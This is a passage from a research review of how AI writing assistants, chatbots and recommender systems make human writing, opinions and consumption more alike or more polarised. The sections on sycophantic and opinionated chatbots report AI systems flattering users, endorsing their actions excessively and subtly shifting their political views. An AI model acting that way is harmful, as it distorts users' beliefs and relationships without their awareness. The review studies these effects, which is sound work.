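Researchers have suggested several reasons for the overlap. In CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School points out that LLMs predict the most likely next word. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that sampled words exactly as often as they occur in its training data would be as varied as those data, whereas Wenger and Kenett cite research in which LLMs' output was narrower. Different companies also train their models on much the same web pages.

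The models in this comparison date from 2024, and all of them answered the same bare request. Real users add details about themselves and what they want, which should make the answers more varied. No participant saw a model's answers, so the comparison shows that the models' suggestions overlap but not that people follow them.

### Stories written with AI ideas

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested whether people follow AI suggestions. They randomly assigned 293 people to three groups and asked each person to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. The first group worked alone, the second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the third could ask for up to five. About 88 per cent of those who could ask for an idea did so. Another 600 people then rated the stories without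 knowing which writers had access to AI.

Access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4 per cent, and access to five raised them by 8.1 per cent. Readers also found the stories more enjoyable. Most of the benefit went to writers who had scored low on the unrelated-nouns test. With five ideas, their novelty ratings rose by 10.7 per cent and they caught up with the high scorers, whose ratings hardly changed.

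Doshi and Hauser scored each story's similarity to the others in its group from 0 to 100, by comparing its embedding with the average embedding of the other stories. Access to one AI idea raised the similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so each rise was about a tenth of that range. The aided stories were also about 5 per cent closer to GPT-4's ideas than the unaided stories were.

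Different embedding models put such scores on different scales, so a one-point rise in one experiment can't be compared with a one-point rise in another, and neither figure shows whether a reader would notice the change. Doshi and Hauser liken the result to a social dilemma, since each writer gains by using AI while the stories as a whole become less varied.

### The average effect

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people working with generative AI to people working without it, and found that AI made their work more alike. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a typical piece of AI-assisted work would score higher on similarity than about 63% of unaided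 work. The result held up in sensitivity checks, and publication bias did not explain it.

The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a paper clip (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). This may be because a defined problem has fewer sensible answers, so users rely more on the assistant's predictable ones.

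A few of the studies gave people a new task after they had stopped using AI, and their ideas were still more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary. If it holds, an assistant could influence even the work people do alone, which Castro and colleagues treat as a source of fresh variety in their account of the homogenisation spiral.

Comparing AI users with people working alone may also exaggerate AI's effect, because outside the laboratory people without AI read and imitate one another. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, ideas in chains of people grew more alike without AI, and showing people many AI examples prevented this.

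### Indian and American writers

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, examined whose habits people adopt when they become more alike, which the studies above don't measure. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly selected participants of each nationality received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, up to ten words at a time.

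With AI, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Texts from the same country also became more alike, but the increase was smaller. To find the direction of the change between countries, Agarwal and colleagues compared writers who had AI with writers from the other country who did not. Indians with AI moved towards the Americans' unaided style by 0.22 standard deviations, while Americans with AI moved towards the Indians' unaided style by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the researchers report no test of the difference between them.

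They also trained a program to guess a writer's country. It was right for 90.6 per cent of texts written without AI and 83.5 per cent of texts written with it. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. The email tasks were not about food or festivals, so AI seems to have changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. AI did not significantly reduce Indian writers' errors, so grammar corrections don't explain the change.

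One Indian participant writing without AI described Diwali as a time to worship the goddess Laxmi and light earthen lamps. Another, writing with AI, described family gatherings, gifts and warmth. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals, but most people ignored these suggestions. Three of 24 Indians chose Christmas without AI and five of 36 with it, which is nearly the same share.

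AI made individual Indian essays more varied in vocabulary while making the Indian and American groups more alike. Without AI, Indian essays repeated words more often than American essays, but with AI their vocabulary was as wide as that of the American essays.

The experiment also shows why people might accept suggestions that don't quite suit them. AI saved Indian writers about a minute and a half per text and supplied 53 per cent of what they wrote, compared with 42 per cent for Americans. In the model by Castro and colleagues, users also put up with a poor match because correcting it takes effort. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with AI spend less time finding ideas in their own memory and more time judging and developing the ones the AI suggests.

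### Assistants that take a side

People who take on an assistant's phrases may also take on its opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant influenced both their posts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

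Two later experiments with 2,582 people covered issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people with a biased assistant moved almost half a point towards its position on a five-point scale. About three quarters considered the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Even those who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the assistant's position, though they chose to reject them and may differ from other participants. The paper's abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, reports that similar suggestions shown as fixed text had less influence and that warning people about the bias did not reduce the shift.

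Mor Naaman of Cornell University worked on all of these autocomplete experiments, so replications by other groups would be valuable. The researchers also deliberately built in the political bias, but ordinary chatbots can influence opinions without being instructed to be biased. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI summaries of history shifted readers' views even though the facts were accurate and the questions neutral.

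### Chatbots that agree with their users

A sycophantic chatbot could make people less alike, because it supports whatever each user already thinks. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, using three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants talked to an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to validate their beliefs or one instructed to challenge them.

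The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the challenging ones did the reverse. People preferred the validating chatbots and thought they were unbiased, but thought the challenging ones were highly biased. The one-sided facts changed people's attitudes, while the validation made the chatbots enjoyable. A friendly chatbot that presents facts from both sides might therefore please users without making them more extreme.

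*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in these experiments. Its own experiment covered 30 kinds of decision, including how much money to give a stranger, how to invest and whether to support an economic policy. Each of the 1,510 US participants made ten decisions. They first said which way they were leaning, then made some decisions without AI, some after a chat with an ordinary chatbot and some after a chat with an especially sycophantic one. The chats lasted about three minutes.

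The researchers measured the gap between the final choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions. If those inclined to be generous give $2 on average and the others give $1, the gap is $1. Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62 per cent of its arguments favouring the user's initial leaning, but it still narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. The more sycophantic version narrowed it less, but did not make it significantly wider than it was without AI. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that AI advice would push people's choices further apart.

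Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot narrowed the gap because it gave people information. Choices converged more when the chatbot mentioned more facts and more opposing arguments. In tasks with a correct answer, such as calculating a tax bill, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. People who correct their mistakes become more alike, and that kind of conformity is desirable. But choices also converged on questions of taste and values, which have no correct answer.

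The researchers suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it, so only an unusual amount misleads them. In line with this, choices converged more among people who used AI at least once a week. Participants also found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is compatible with Rathje and colleagues' finding, since people can prefer agreement to challenge without always wanting more agreement.

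A chatbot's agreement may do more harm in personal quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In one experiment, described in the paper's 2025 preprint, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The sycophantic version made them less willing to repair the relationship than a version designed to be less agreeable. This comparison does not show whether they would have been more willing without any AI.

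### Chatbots that moderate opinions

Chatbots can also reduce polarisation when designed to. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* reports two randomised experiments with 811 and 838 Americans. In the first, a chatbot that argued for moderate positions reduced ideological polarisation over US support for Ukraine by about 20 percentage points. In the second, on immigration, people ended up about 10 percentage points closer to moderate positions. Human persuaders and a fixed text had about the same effect, so the argument may have mattered more than the use of a chatbot.

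In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), participants argued for or against their own view, either with a chatbot or in an essay they wrote alone. Debating the chatbot was not consistently better than writing the essay at improving attitudes towards the other side. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) used chatbots that represented one of the parties. Some represented the participant's own party but disagreed with the participant, and others represented the rival party but agreed.

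As in the earlier models of opinion and writing style, a chatbot that echoes each user drives people apart if it exaggerates their views, while one that tells everyone the same thing brings them together around its own bias.

The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment favoured each user's side but also gave everyone some of the same facts, and the shared facts had the larger effect. That could change if people choose chatbots that suit their politics. Hvylya's *Grok Nudges Right, GPT Nudges Left* describes a Financial Times analysis of 61 political topics, in which different chatbots pushed simulated users in different directions. On average, the chatbots still steered committed partisans on both sides away from extreme beliefs. Because the users were simulated, the analysis shows what chatbots argue for, not how people respond.

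### A single link of the loop

In all of these experiments with people, the researchers tested how the system affected participants and left the model unchanged. Nobody trained a new model on Doshi and Hauser's AI-assisted stories to see whether its ideas would be narrower than GPT-4's. Of the earlier experiments with people, only Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces included such a training step. The homogenisation spiral requires both conformity after one session and for the narrower output to dominate the next model's training data.

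Most participants also used an unfamiliar assistant for a few minutes. Regular users might learn to steer a chatbot towards what they want, or tire of the ideas it suggests most often. They might also come to rely on it more.

### Ways to keep variety

The simplest remedy is to change the models' instructions. Wenger and Kenett repeated the creative-uses test after telling the models to be imaginative, and the average distance between models rose from 0.459 to 0.503. When they also asked for bold answers and promised $200 for the highest score, it reached 0.576, which closed about two fifths of the gap between models and people. An instruction to be bland and unoriginal also raised the distance, to 0.492, so part of the gain may come from any departure from the standard instruction, "You are a helpful assistant."

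Other attempts have had less success. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that varying the briefs, keywords and prompting strategies made individual ideas more novel, but the models still proposed similar solutions, most of them digital. Dolan describes later work by Wenger and Kenett in which settings that made word choice more random led to nonsense.

More varied suggestions from an AI assistant can make people's writing more varied. According to *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), Padmakumar and He found that the similarity of people's essays depended on how diverse their assistant's suggestions were. The order of work may also matter. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before using AI, and in Li and colleagues' story chains, a plan written by a person made the finished stories more diverse.

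Castro and colleagues derive two further remedies from their theory but have not tested them on people. One is to make it easier for users to say what they want, for instance through saved preferences or voice input. If the effort required falls fast enough from one AI model to the next, diversity recovers completely in their theoretical model. The other is to train the AI on data that slightly over-represent unusual preferences, which can serve the population better than data that represent its preferences accurately.

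Developers could also reward variety during training by giving an answer a higher score when it differs from the model's other answers to the same request. Users would still have to choose the less obvious options. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, giving writers access to five ideas instead of one lowered the added similarity only from 0.87 to 0.72 points.

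## Audits and usage records of recommender systems

The experiments on feeds and AI assistants lasted between a few minutes and six months, but people have used recommender systems for many years. Researchers can study these systems in normal use in three main ways: by comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one, using automated accounts to collect recommendations, or analysing logs of what people watched, bought or played.

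### What ranking adds to a chronological feed

When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it left a random 1 per cent of its users with a chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this group to measure which politicians gained from the ranking. They defined amplification as

(share of ranked-feed users reached / share of chronological-feed users reached) − 1

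If a party's tweets reach 3 per cent of people with ranked feeds and 2 per cent of people with chronological ones, the amplification is 50 per cent.

The researchers applied this measure to tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its rival on the left in every country except Germany, where the difference was not significant. In Canada, it amplified the Conservatives by 167 per cent and the Liberals by 43 per cent. But individual politicians on the right gained no more amplification than those on the left.

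Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each user only once. Suppose a party has two politicians, and ranking doubles each one's reach from 10 to 20 per cent of users. If their audiences were identical before and don't overlap now, the party's reach quadruples from 10 to 40 per cent. If their audiences are still identical, it only doubles to 20 per cent.

Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones, which is evidence against the idea that it favours extremes. Under one set of bias ratings, it amplified partisan US news outlets more than centrist ones, but under another, it amplified the most left-wing outlets relatively little.

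For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feeds of 806 Twitter users in February 2023, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts those users followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, with the two sets mixed together. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the latest ones (by 0.47 standard deviations), more hostility towards the other political side (0.24) and stronger partisanship (0.24). They also made readers feel worse about the other side (0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08).

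Piccardi and colleagues found in a field experiment that hostile posts made people colder towards the other party, but it was unclear whether ranking showed people more of these posts. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking did so in early 2023, but they measured feelings immediately after each tweet, so their result doesn't show a lasting change in affective polarisation.

Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the political tweets in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues therefore simulated a feed of the tweets that people said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Giving people what they ask for might make a feed less hostile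 but more like an echo chamber.

Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared the answers with both of their feeds, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to enter the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. The researchers also found that people engage more with content they disagree with. If X treats an angry reply as a sign of interest, the resulting loop would show people more opposing views, the reverse of a filter bubble. It could still make them more hostile.

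The algorithm also influences chronological feeds. Gauthier and colleagues showed that X's algorithm changes whom people follow, and posts from those accounts then appear in the chronological feed too. Twitter's control group also saw tweets shared by people with ranked feeds, so Huszár and colleagues expect their figures to understate the effect. Twitter used the differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment changed the system it was measuring.

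### Automated accounts on TikTok

TikTok's main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so researchers often study it with automated accounts, or "sock puppets". *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 week-long runs with such accounts in three US states. Each partisan account first watched up to 400 videos favouring one party, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended.

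*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5 per cent more content from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts saw about 7.5 per cent more content from the other side, most of it attacks on Democrats. Differences in likes, comments, shares and follower counts did not explain the gap. However, the Republican training videos came more often from independent creators and the Democratic ones from officeholders, which may have affected what TikTok recommended.

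Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, tested whether recommendations become more one-sided over time. They ran 68 accounts and used an LLM to decide which videos to watch in full, like and bookmark. In one part of the audit, 32 accounts started with videos on a single disputed topic, then spent 15 days responding both to videos that matched their topic and opinion and to any cooking videos that appeared.

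The eight accounts interested in US politics received 5,117 political videos in total, while the eight interested in climate change received only six videos on that topic, and their feeds mostly showed cooking videos instead. TikTok quickly began showing the political accounts mostly videos from their own side, but further rounds of feedback over the 15 days did not make its recommendations more one-sided.

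In January 2026, four more accounts responded equally to both sides of US politics. They saw mostly left-leaning videos, the opposite of the skew in 2024. In both periods, the favoured videos tended to oppose the party holding the presidency, so the supply of videos may matter as much as any fixed leaning in the algorithm. The 2026 test used only four accounts over nine days, which is too little data to settle this.

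These audits replace the person in the loop with an account that follows a rule. Stray and colleagues warn that bots with rigid habits can greatly overstate how much extreme content a system recommends to people. A rule can also have the opposite effect. Pecher and colleagues' accounts liked every cooking video they saw, which probably helped cooking videos displace those about climate change. Both audits also used new accounts, so they cannot show what happens after years of use.

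### Access under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to undergo independent audits and gives researchers some rights to access data. Pecher and colleagues relied on the DSA for permission to run their accounts, which might otherwise have breached TikTok's terms of service, but they still had to observe the system from outside.

Several platforms have introduced or reopened data services for researchers in response to the act, but these can be unreliable. Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025), in *Forgetful by Design?*, ran the same eleven searches through YouTube's data service every week for six months. The number of videos they could retrieve from a given period fell sharply within 20 to 60 days of publication, although the videos were still on YouTube. A researcher who collected old and new videos on the same day could mistake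 the shortage of older results for a recent surge in interest.

Public data also leave out what each person saw. TikTok for Science's *Did TikTok fuel the violence of autumn 2026 in France?* (2026) analysed 964,000 public videos about two waves of protest, then asked users to donate their watch histories to fill this gap. In November, Holt's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* (2026) reported that the EU had accused TikTok of breaching EU content rules and said the company must change its main feed to protect users' mental health.

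### Separating preference from recommendation on YouTube

Usage logs record the behaviour of real people, but they don't show whether someone who clicked on a recommendation would have found the item without it. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. Earlier estimates that recommenders generate 10 to 30 per cent of a site's activity are therefore probably too high.

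Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined viewing logs with automated accounts. They chose 125 real viewing histories, 93 of them from people who watched far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had actually watched, while the other three followed recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always choosing the top video in the sidebar.

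On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the person had chosen. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. When other bots switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences.

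This is good evidence that YouTube did not push passive viewers towards extremes in 2021 and 2022. It is weaker evidence about where viewers' preferences came from, because earlier recommendations may have helped to form them. Real viewers also choose among recommendations. If 29 of 30 suggested videos are moderate and someone picks the one that isn't, the recommender has still made that video easier to find.

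Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, and obtained their YouTube histories for the year between. The surveys asked how willing people were to support groups that break the law or use violence for their cause. The researchers compared 52 people whose answers became much more extreme with 286 whose answers stayed about the same.

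The first group watched videos with 6.8 per cent more angry language and 13 per cent more language of grievance, but their exposure to both fell during the year, which does not fit a pattern of simple escalation. Chandio and Nithyanand also found that changes in what channels produced mostly came before changes in what people watched. For anger in the more extreme group, the influence seemed to run both ways, so creators may also have been responding to their audience.

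These results are tentative. In their statistical tests, the researchers treated thousands of videos from the 52 people's histories as independent observations, which overstates the precision of the results. Each person answered questions on two issues, and the researchers used whichever answer had moved more towards extremism, so random variation could account for part of the shift. The histories also don't show what YouTube recommended.

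### Do listeners and buyers become more alike?

The best-known evidence of conformity in real purchases comes from *Recommender Systems and their Effects on Consumers* (Fleder, Hosanagar and Buja, 2008), which found that people's music purchases became more similar after they received recommendations. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the data covered iTunes purchases by people who had signed up for a service that suggests songs.

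Some of this similarity arose because people bought more, just as longer purchase histories raised similarity in the shopping simulations. But Fleder and colleagues found that people bought a more similar mix of music even with the number of purchases held constant. The result resembles the diversity paradox in simulations, since recommendations exposed individuals to more products while making the group more alike.

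In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) measured how similar the songs each user played were to one another. Listening through recommendations was associated with less variety, and users whose listening became more varied over time came to rely less on recommendations. This does not prove that the recommendations narrowed users' taste, because people in an exploratory mood may prefer to search for themselves.

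Stronger evidence comes from a randomised experiment on Spotify, in which personalised recommendations increased streaming but made each person's consumption less varied and different people's consumption less alike. Both effects on variety and similarity are the opposite of those found on iTunes. One possible reason is that the two systems personalised to different degrees, since people's consumption becomes more alike when they receive the same suggestions but can stay different when the suggestions are personal.

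*Follow the Guides* (2021), which analysed listening on the streaming service Deezer, found that the effect of recommendations on diversity depended on how people used them. Playlists chosen by editors and those chosen by algorithms may have opposite effects, which an average over all users can hide.

### National trends in affective polarisation

Ranking algorithms alone cannot explain where or when affective polarisation, or hostility between parties, has risen. If they were the main cause, it should have risen wherever people adopted social media, but the Reuters Institute's review found a rise only in some countries. In the United States, the rise started about four decades ago, long before Twitter began to rank its feed in 2016.

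Feeds could still make existing divisions worse. In the earlier model of two groups that see their own views exaggerated by 20 per cent, the gap between them grows by 2 per cent per round. Over ten rounds, it widens by 0.44 in a country where it starts at 2, but by only 0.044 in one where it starts at 0.2. If other forces, such as less hostile politicians, shrink the gap by 3 per cent per round, polarisation falls in both countries even though feeds are increasing it.

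A rising or falling national trend therefore doesn't show whether feeds do harm. Stray and colleagues also warn against inferring individual behaviour from regional averages. Even if hostility is highest where people use the internet most, the hostile people may not be the heavy users. In the United States, for example, the hostility could come from older people who watch a lot of cable news.

### The missing records

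Each method records a different part of the loop:

| Study | What the system showed | What people chose | What people thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Milli and colleagues | Yes, at one point in time | No | Yes, after each tweet |
| Pecher and colleagues | Yes, to bots | No | No |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Yes, to bots | Yes | No |
| Chandio and Nithyanand | No | Yes, for a year | Yes, at the start and end |

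None of the five studies follows the same people through a series of known updates to the recommender system. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that researchers need records that do this to study how people and recommender systems influence each other.

A log of views alone is not enough to tell why someone's viewing changed. Suppose political videos rise from 10 to 30 per cent of what a person watches. If the person began searching for politics before the recommendations changed, the interest probably came first. If the recommendations changed first, the system may have prompted the interest. If thousands of people's recommendations changed on the day the company installed a retrained model, the update is the likely cause.

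Stray and colleagues suggest experiments that would fill part of the gap. Researchers would apply one measure, such as how extreme a video is, to what people watch, what the system recommends and what people believe. One experiment could use a browser extension to play extreme videos in the background and test how much the recommendations change. Another could add such videos to people's feeds and test whether their beliefs change. With results on a common scale, researchers could estimate how much of a shift remains after one full cycle of the loop. They would still need the company's help to measure what retraining adds.

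## Changes in language, research and ideas since chatbots spread

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the chatbot gained more than 100 million users within two months. Because the starting date is clear, researchers can check whether people's speech, writing and choice of subject changed from that month on. But they have no unaffected comparison group, since even people who never use a chatbot read text that others wrote with one. Researchers therefore have to estimate what would have happened without chatbots.

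### ChatGPT's favourite words in podcasts

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied podcasts because people in unscripted conversation, unlike writers, cannot paste in ChatGPT's words without adopting them. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 English-language episodes. The researchers kept only episodes in which at least two speakers took turns and a program trained on human ratings classified the speech as spontaneous.

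To find the words that ChatGPT uses more often than people do, researchers had GPT models polish texts written before ChatGPT's release and noted which words became more common. "Delve" came at or near the top, along with words such as "showcase", "intricacies" and "meticulous".

They then used the synthetic-control method to estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. They chose words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and combined them in proportions that made the mix rise and fall like "delve" before the release. The later frequency of the mix serves as the estimate. If the mix predicts that 100 in every 10,000 episodes will contain "delve" and 144 do, the word is 44 per cent above the estimate. The table shows this difference for each type of podcast:

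| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after the release | Last six months of data, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sports | −7% | Not stated |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The early rise is statistically clear for science and technology and for business, and borderline for education. Other words rose besides "delve". Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common relative to their estimates, 13 of them clearly, and two clearly became less common. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with 28 false release dates, all early enough to exclude the period after ChatGPT's real release, they found almost no change in these words.

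This is good evidence that ChatGPT influenced how people talk, but it doesn't show that they talk more alike. If 95 per cent of speakers say "explore" and 5 per cent say "delve", two speakers chosen at random use the same word 90.5 per cent of the time. If the share who say "delve" rises to 10 per cent, they match only 82 per cent of the time, so the spread of a rare word has made speech more varied. Conformity would require the words ChatGPT favours to replace the alternatives, and the researchers found no matching decline in the words that ChatGPT tends not to use.

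The later drop in "delve" suggests that people can also resist chatbots' influence on their language. It began around mid-2024, as the word became widely known as a sign of AI writing, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their estimates. Yakura and colleagues think speakers started to avoid "delve" to sound authentic. Another possible reason is that newer GPT models use the word much less and remove it from texts they edit, so people see it less often. The podcast data can't separate the two explanations, but under either one the rise in "delve" was not self-reinforcing.

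### Picking up a chatbot's words in conversation

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people to test whether talking to a chatbot can change someone's vocabulary. Participants played 12 rounds of a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". The researchers chose the synonym at random. When participants described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61 per cent of the time and the alternative 17 per cent of the time.

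Participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles, and afterwards described new pictures for an imagined human partner without the chatbot. They still used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

The researchers say people pick up words from each other to a similar degree. The experiment shows only an effect lasting minutes, and each pair consisted of familiar words. It doesn't show how long people keep a new word or how many conversations it would take to displace an old one.

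### News in 34 languages

In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) looked for similar changes in written news. For each language, Juzek took up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021, gave GPT-4.1-mini the first half of each, and compared the model's ending with the original. In English, forms of "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings but only 16 of the human ones. Verbs meaning "emphasize" were among the words the model overused in 24 of the 34 languages.

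The 20 words that the model most overuses in each language became more common in the news between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024 in 26 languages and less common in eight. Their frequency rose by 15.1 per cent on average, while that of comparison words, which the model uses about as often as people do, fell by 4.5 per cent. The overused words became 88.9 per cent more common in Romanian and 25.5 per cent more common in English, but 33.2 per cent less common in Persian and 29.9 per cent less common in Japanese. With the top 50 words instead of the top 20, the average rise was 9.9 per cent.

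The changes were statistically significant in all 34 languages, including those where the words declined. With billions of words of text, almost any change is statistically significant, so the pattern across languages is better evidence than the result for any one language. The collection's mix of news sites also varied from year to year, and Juzek did not know which site each sentence came from.

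Journalists may have adopted the words themselves or published text that an AI wrote or edited, and these figures do not separate the two. Juzek also cautions that the results do not mean that languages are becoming more similar overall. Models also differ in which words they overuse. The ranking for Google's Gemini had a correlation of only 0.46 with the GPT ranking, so the language of people who use different chatbots may not all change in the same way.

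### What rewriting does to variety

The spread of a few words is weak evidence of how varied writing is, so researchers have to measure variety separately. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues measured it in more than 880,000 texts for *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026). They scored each text for the complexity of its writing and calculated the variance of the scores. If all the texts were equally complex, the variance would be zero, whether the writing was simple or elaborate.

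The paper's best-known result, a fall in variance of 21 to 50 per cent, comes from an experiment in which models rewrote existing texts, so it does not mean that the public's writing has become that much less varied. The researchers took 1,000 stories from Reddit and 1,000 research abstracts, all from before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rephrase them or correct their grammar. The paper presents 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text in detail. Variance fell in 11 of them, by between 16 per cent and about half, and rose by 23 per cent when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts.

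The effect on a whole population depends on how many people use a model and how far it shifts their average style. Suppose a fifth of all texts go through a model that cuts the variance in their complexity by 30 per cent. If average complexity stays the same, the variance across all texts falls by only 6 per cent. If the model also makes texts more complex by half a standard deviation, the gap between edited and unedited texts adds variance, and the total falls by 2 per cent. With a shift of a full standard deviation, total variance rises by 10 per cent.

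### Has writing become less varied over time?

Sourati and colleagues analysed 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science abstracts, most published between 2018 and late 2024. In all three collections, the variance of the texts' complexity fell faster after ChatGPT's release than before.

Variance in abstracts was already falling before the release, then fell nearly three times as fast. Reddit stories had shown no clear trend before the release. News articles had been growing slightly more varied until their variance dropped sharply at the release. Reporters could hardly have changed their habits that quickly, so the drop may have another cause, such as a change in what the news site published.

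The researchers also ran a Granger test to check whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months helps predict later variance better than past variance alone. It did for abstracts and Reddit stories, but not for news. The Reddit result is fragile because the test used the previous 20 months of both series, so the researchers had to estimate about 40 coefficients from 63 months of data, only the last two years of which came after ChatGPT's release. A Granger test also cannot rule out a third factor that affects both series, such as an influx of new writers.

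The rewriting experiment and the trends show changes in the same direction, but the sizes of those changes aren't comparable. The experiment measured what happens when a model edits every text and nobody revises the result. The trends include people who never used AI, people who used it for a sentence or two, and changes unrelated to AI.

### Scientific papers before and after ChatGPT

Studies of scientific writing agree that AI has changed its style, but they agree less on whether it has made papers more alike. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) found that authors who used GPT, both junior and senior, moved markedly towards its style, while non-users' writing changed less. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) found that AI-assisted papers from other countries moved closer to American scientific English after 2022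 than comparable papers without AI. The increase in similarity was about 0.5 per cent in engineering and technology and 0.2 per cent in the social sciences. The two groups had not been diverging before ChatGPT's release, so an older trend is a less likely explanation.

The content of research papers may be growing more alike too. *More of the same?* (2026) compared papers with a sample of recent work and found that a growing share contained passages similar in meaning to passages in the sample. The sample size was fixed, so the growth of the literature did not create more chances for a match. The largest increase coincided with the spread of AI-assisted writing, but papers were already growing more alike. LLMs may have sped up the trend, but the study did not separate their effect from other causes.

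A longer record shows how easily a before-and-after comparison can mislead. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) covers 44 years of papers from CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. It measures the share of distinct four-word phrases that appear in at least two papers:

| Years | Share of phrases that papers have in common |
|---|---|
| 1982 | 0.61% |
| 2009 to 2020, average | 0.39% |
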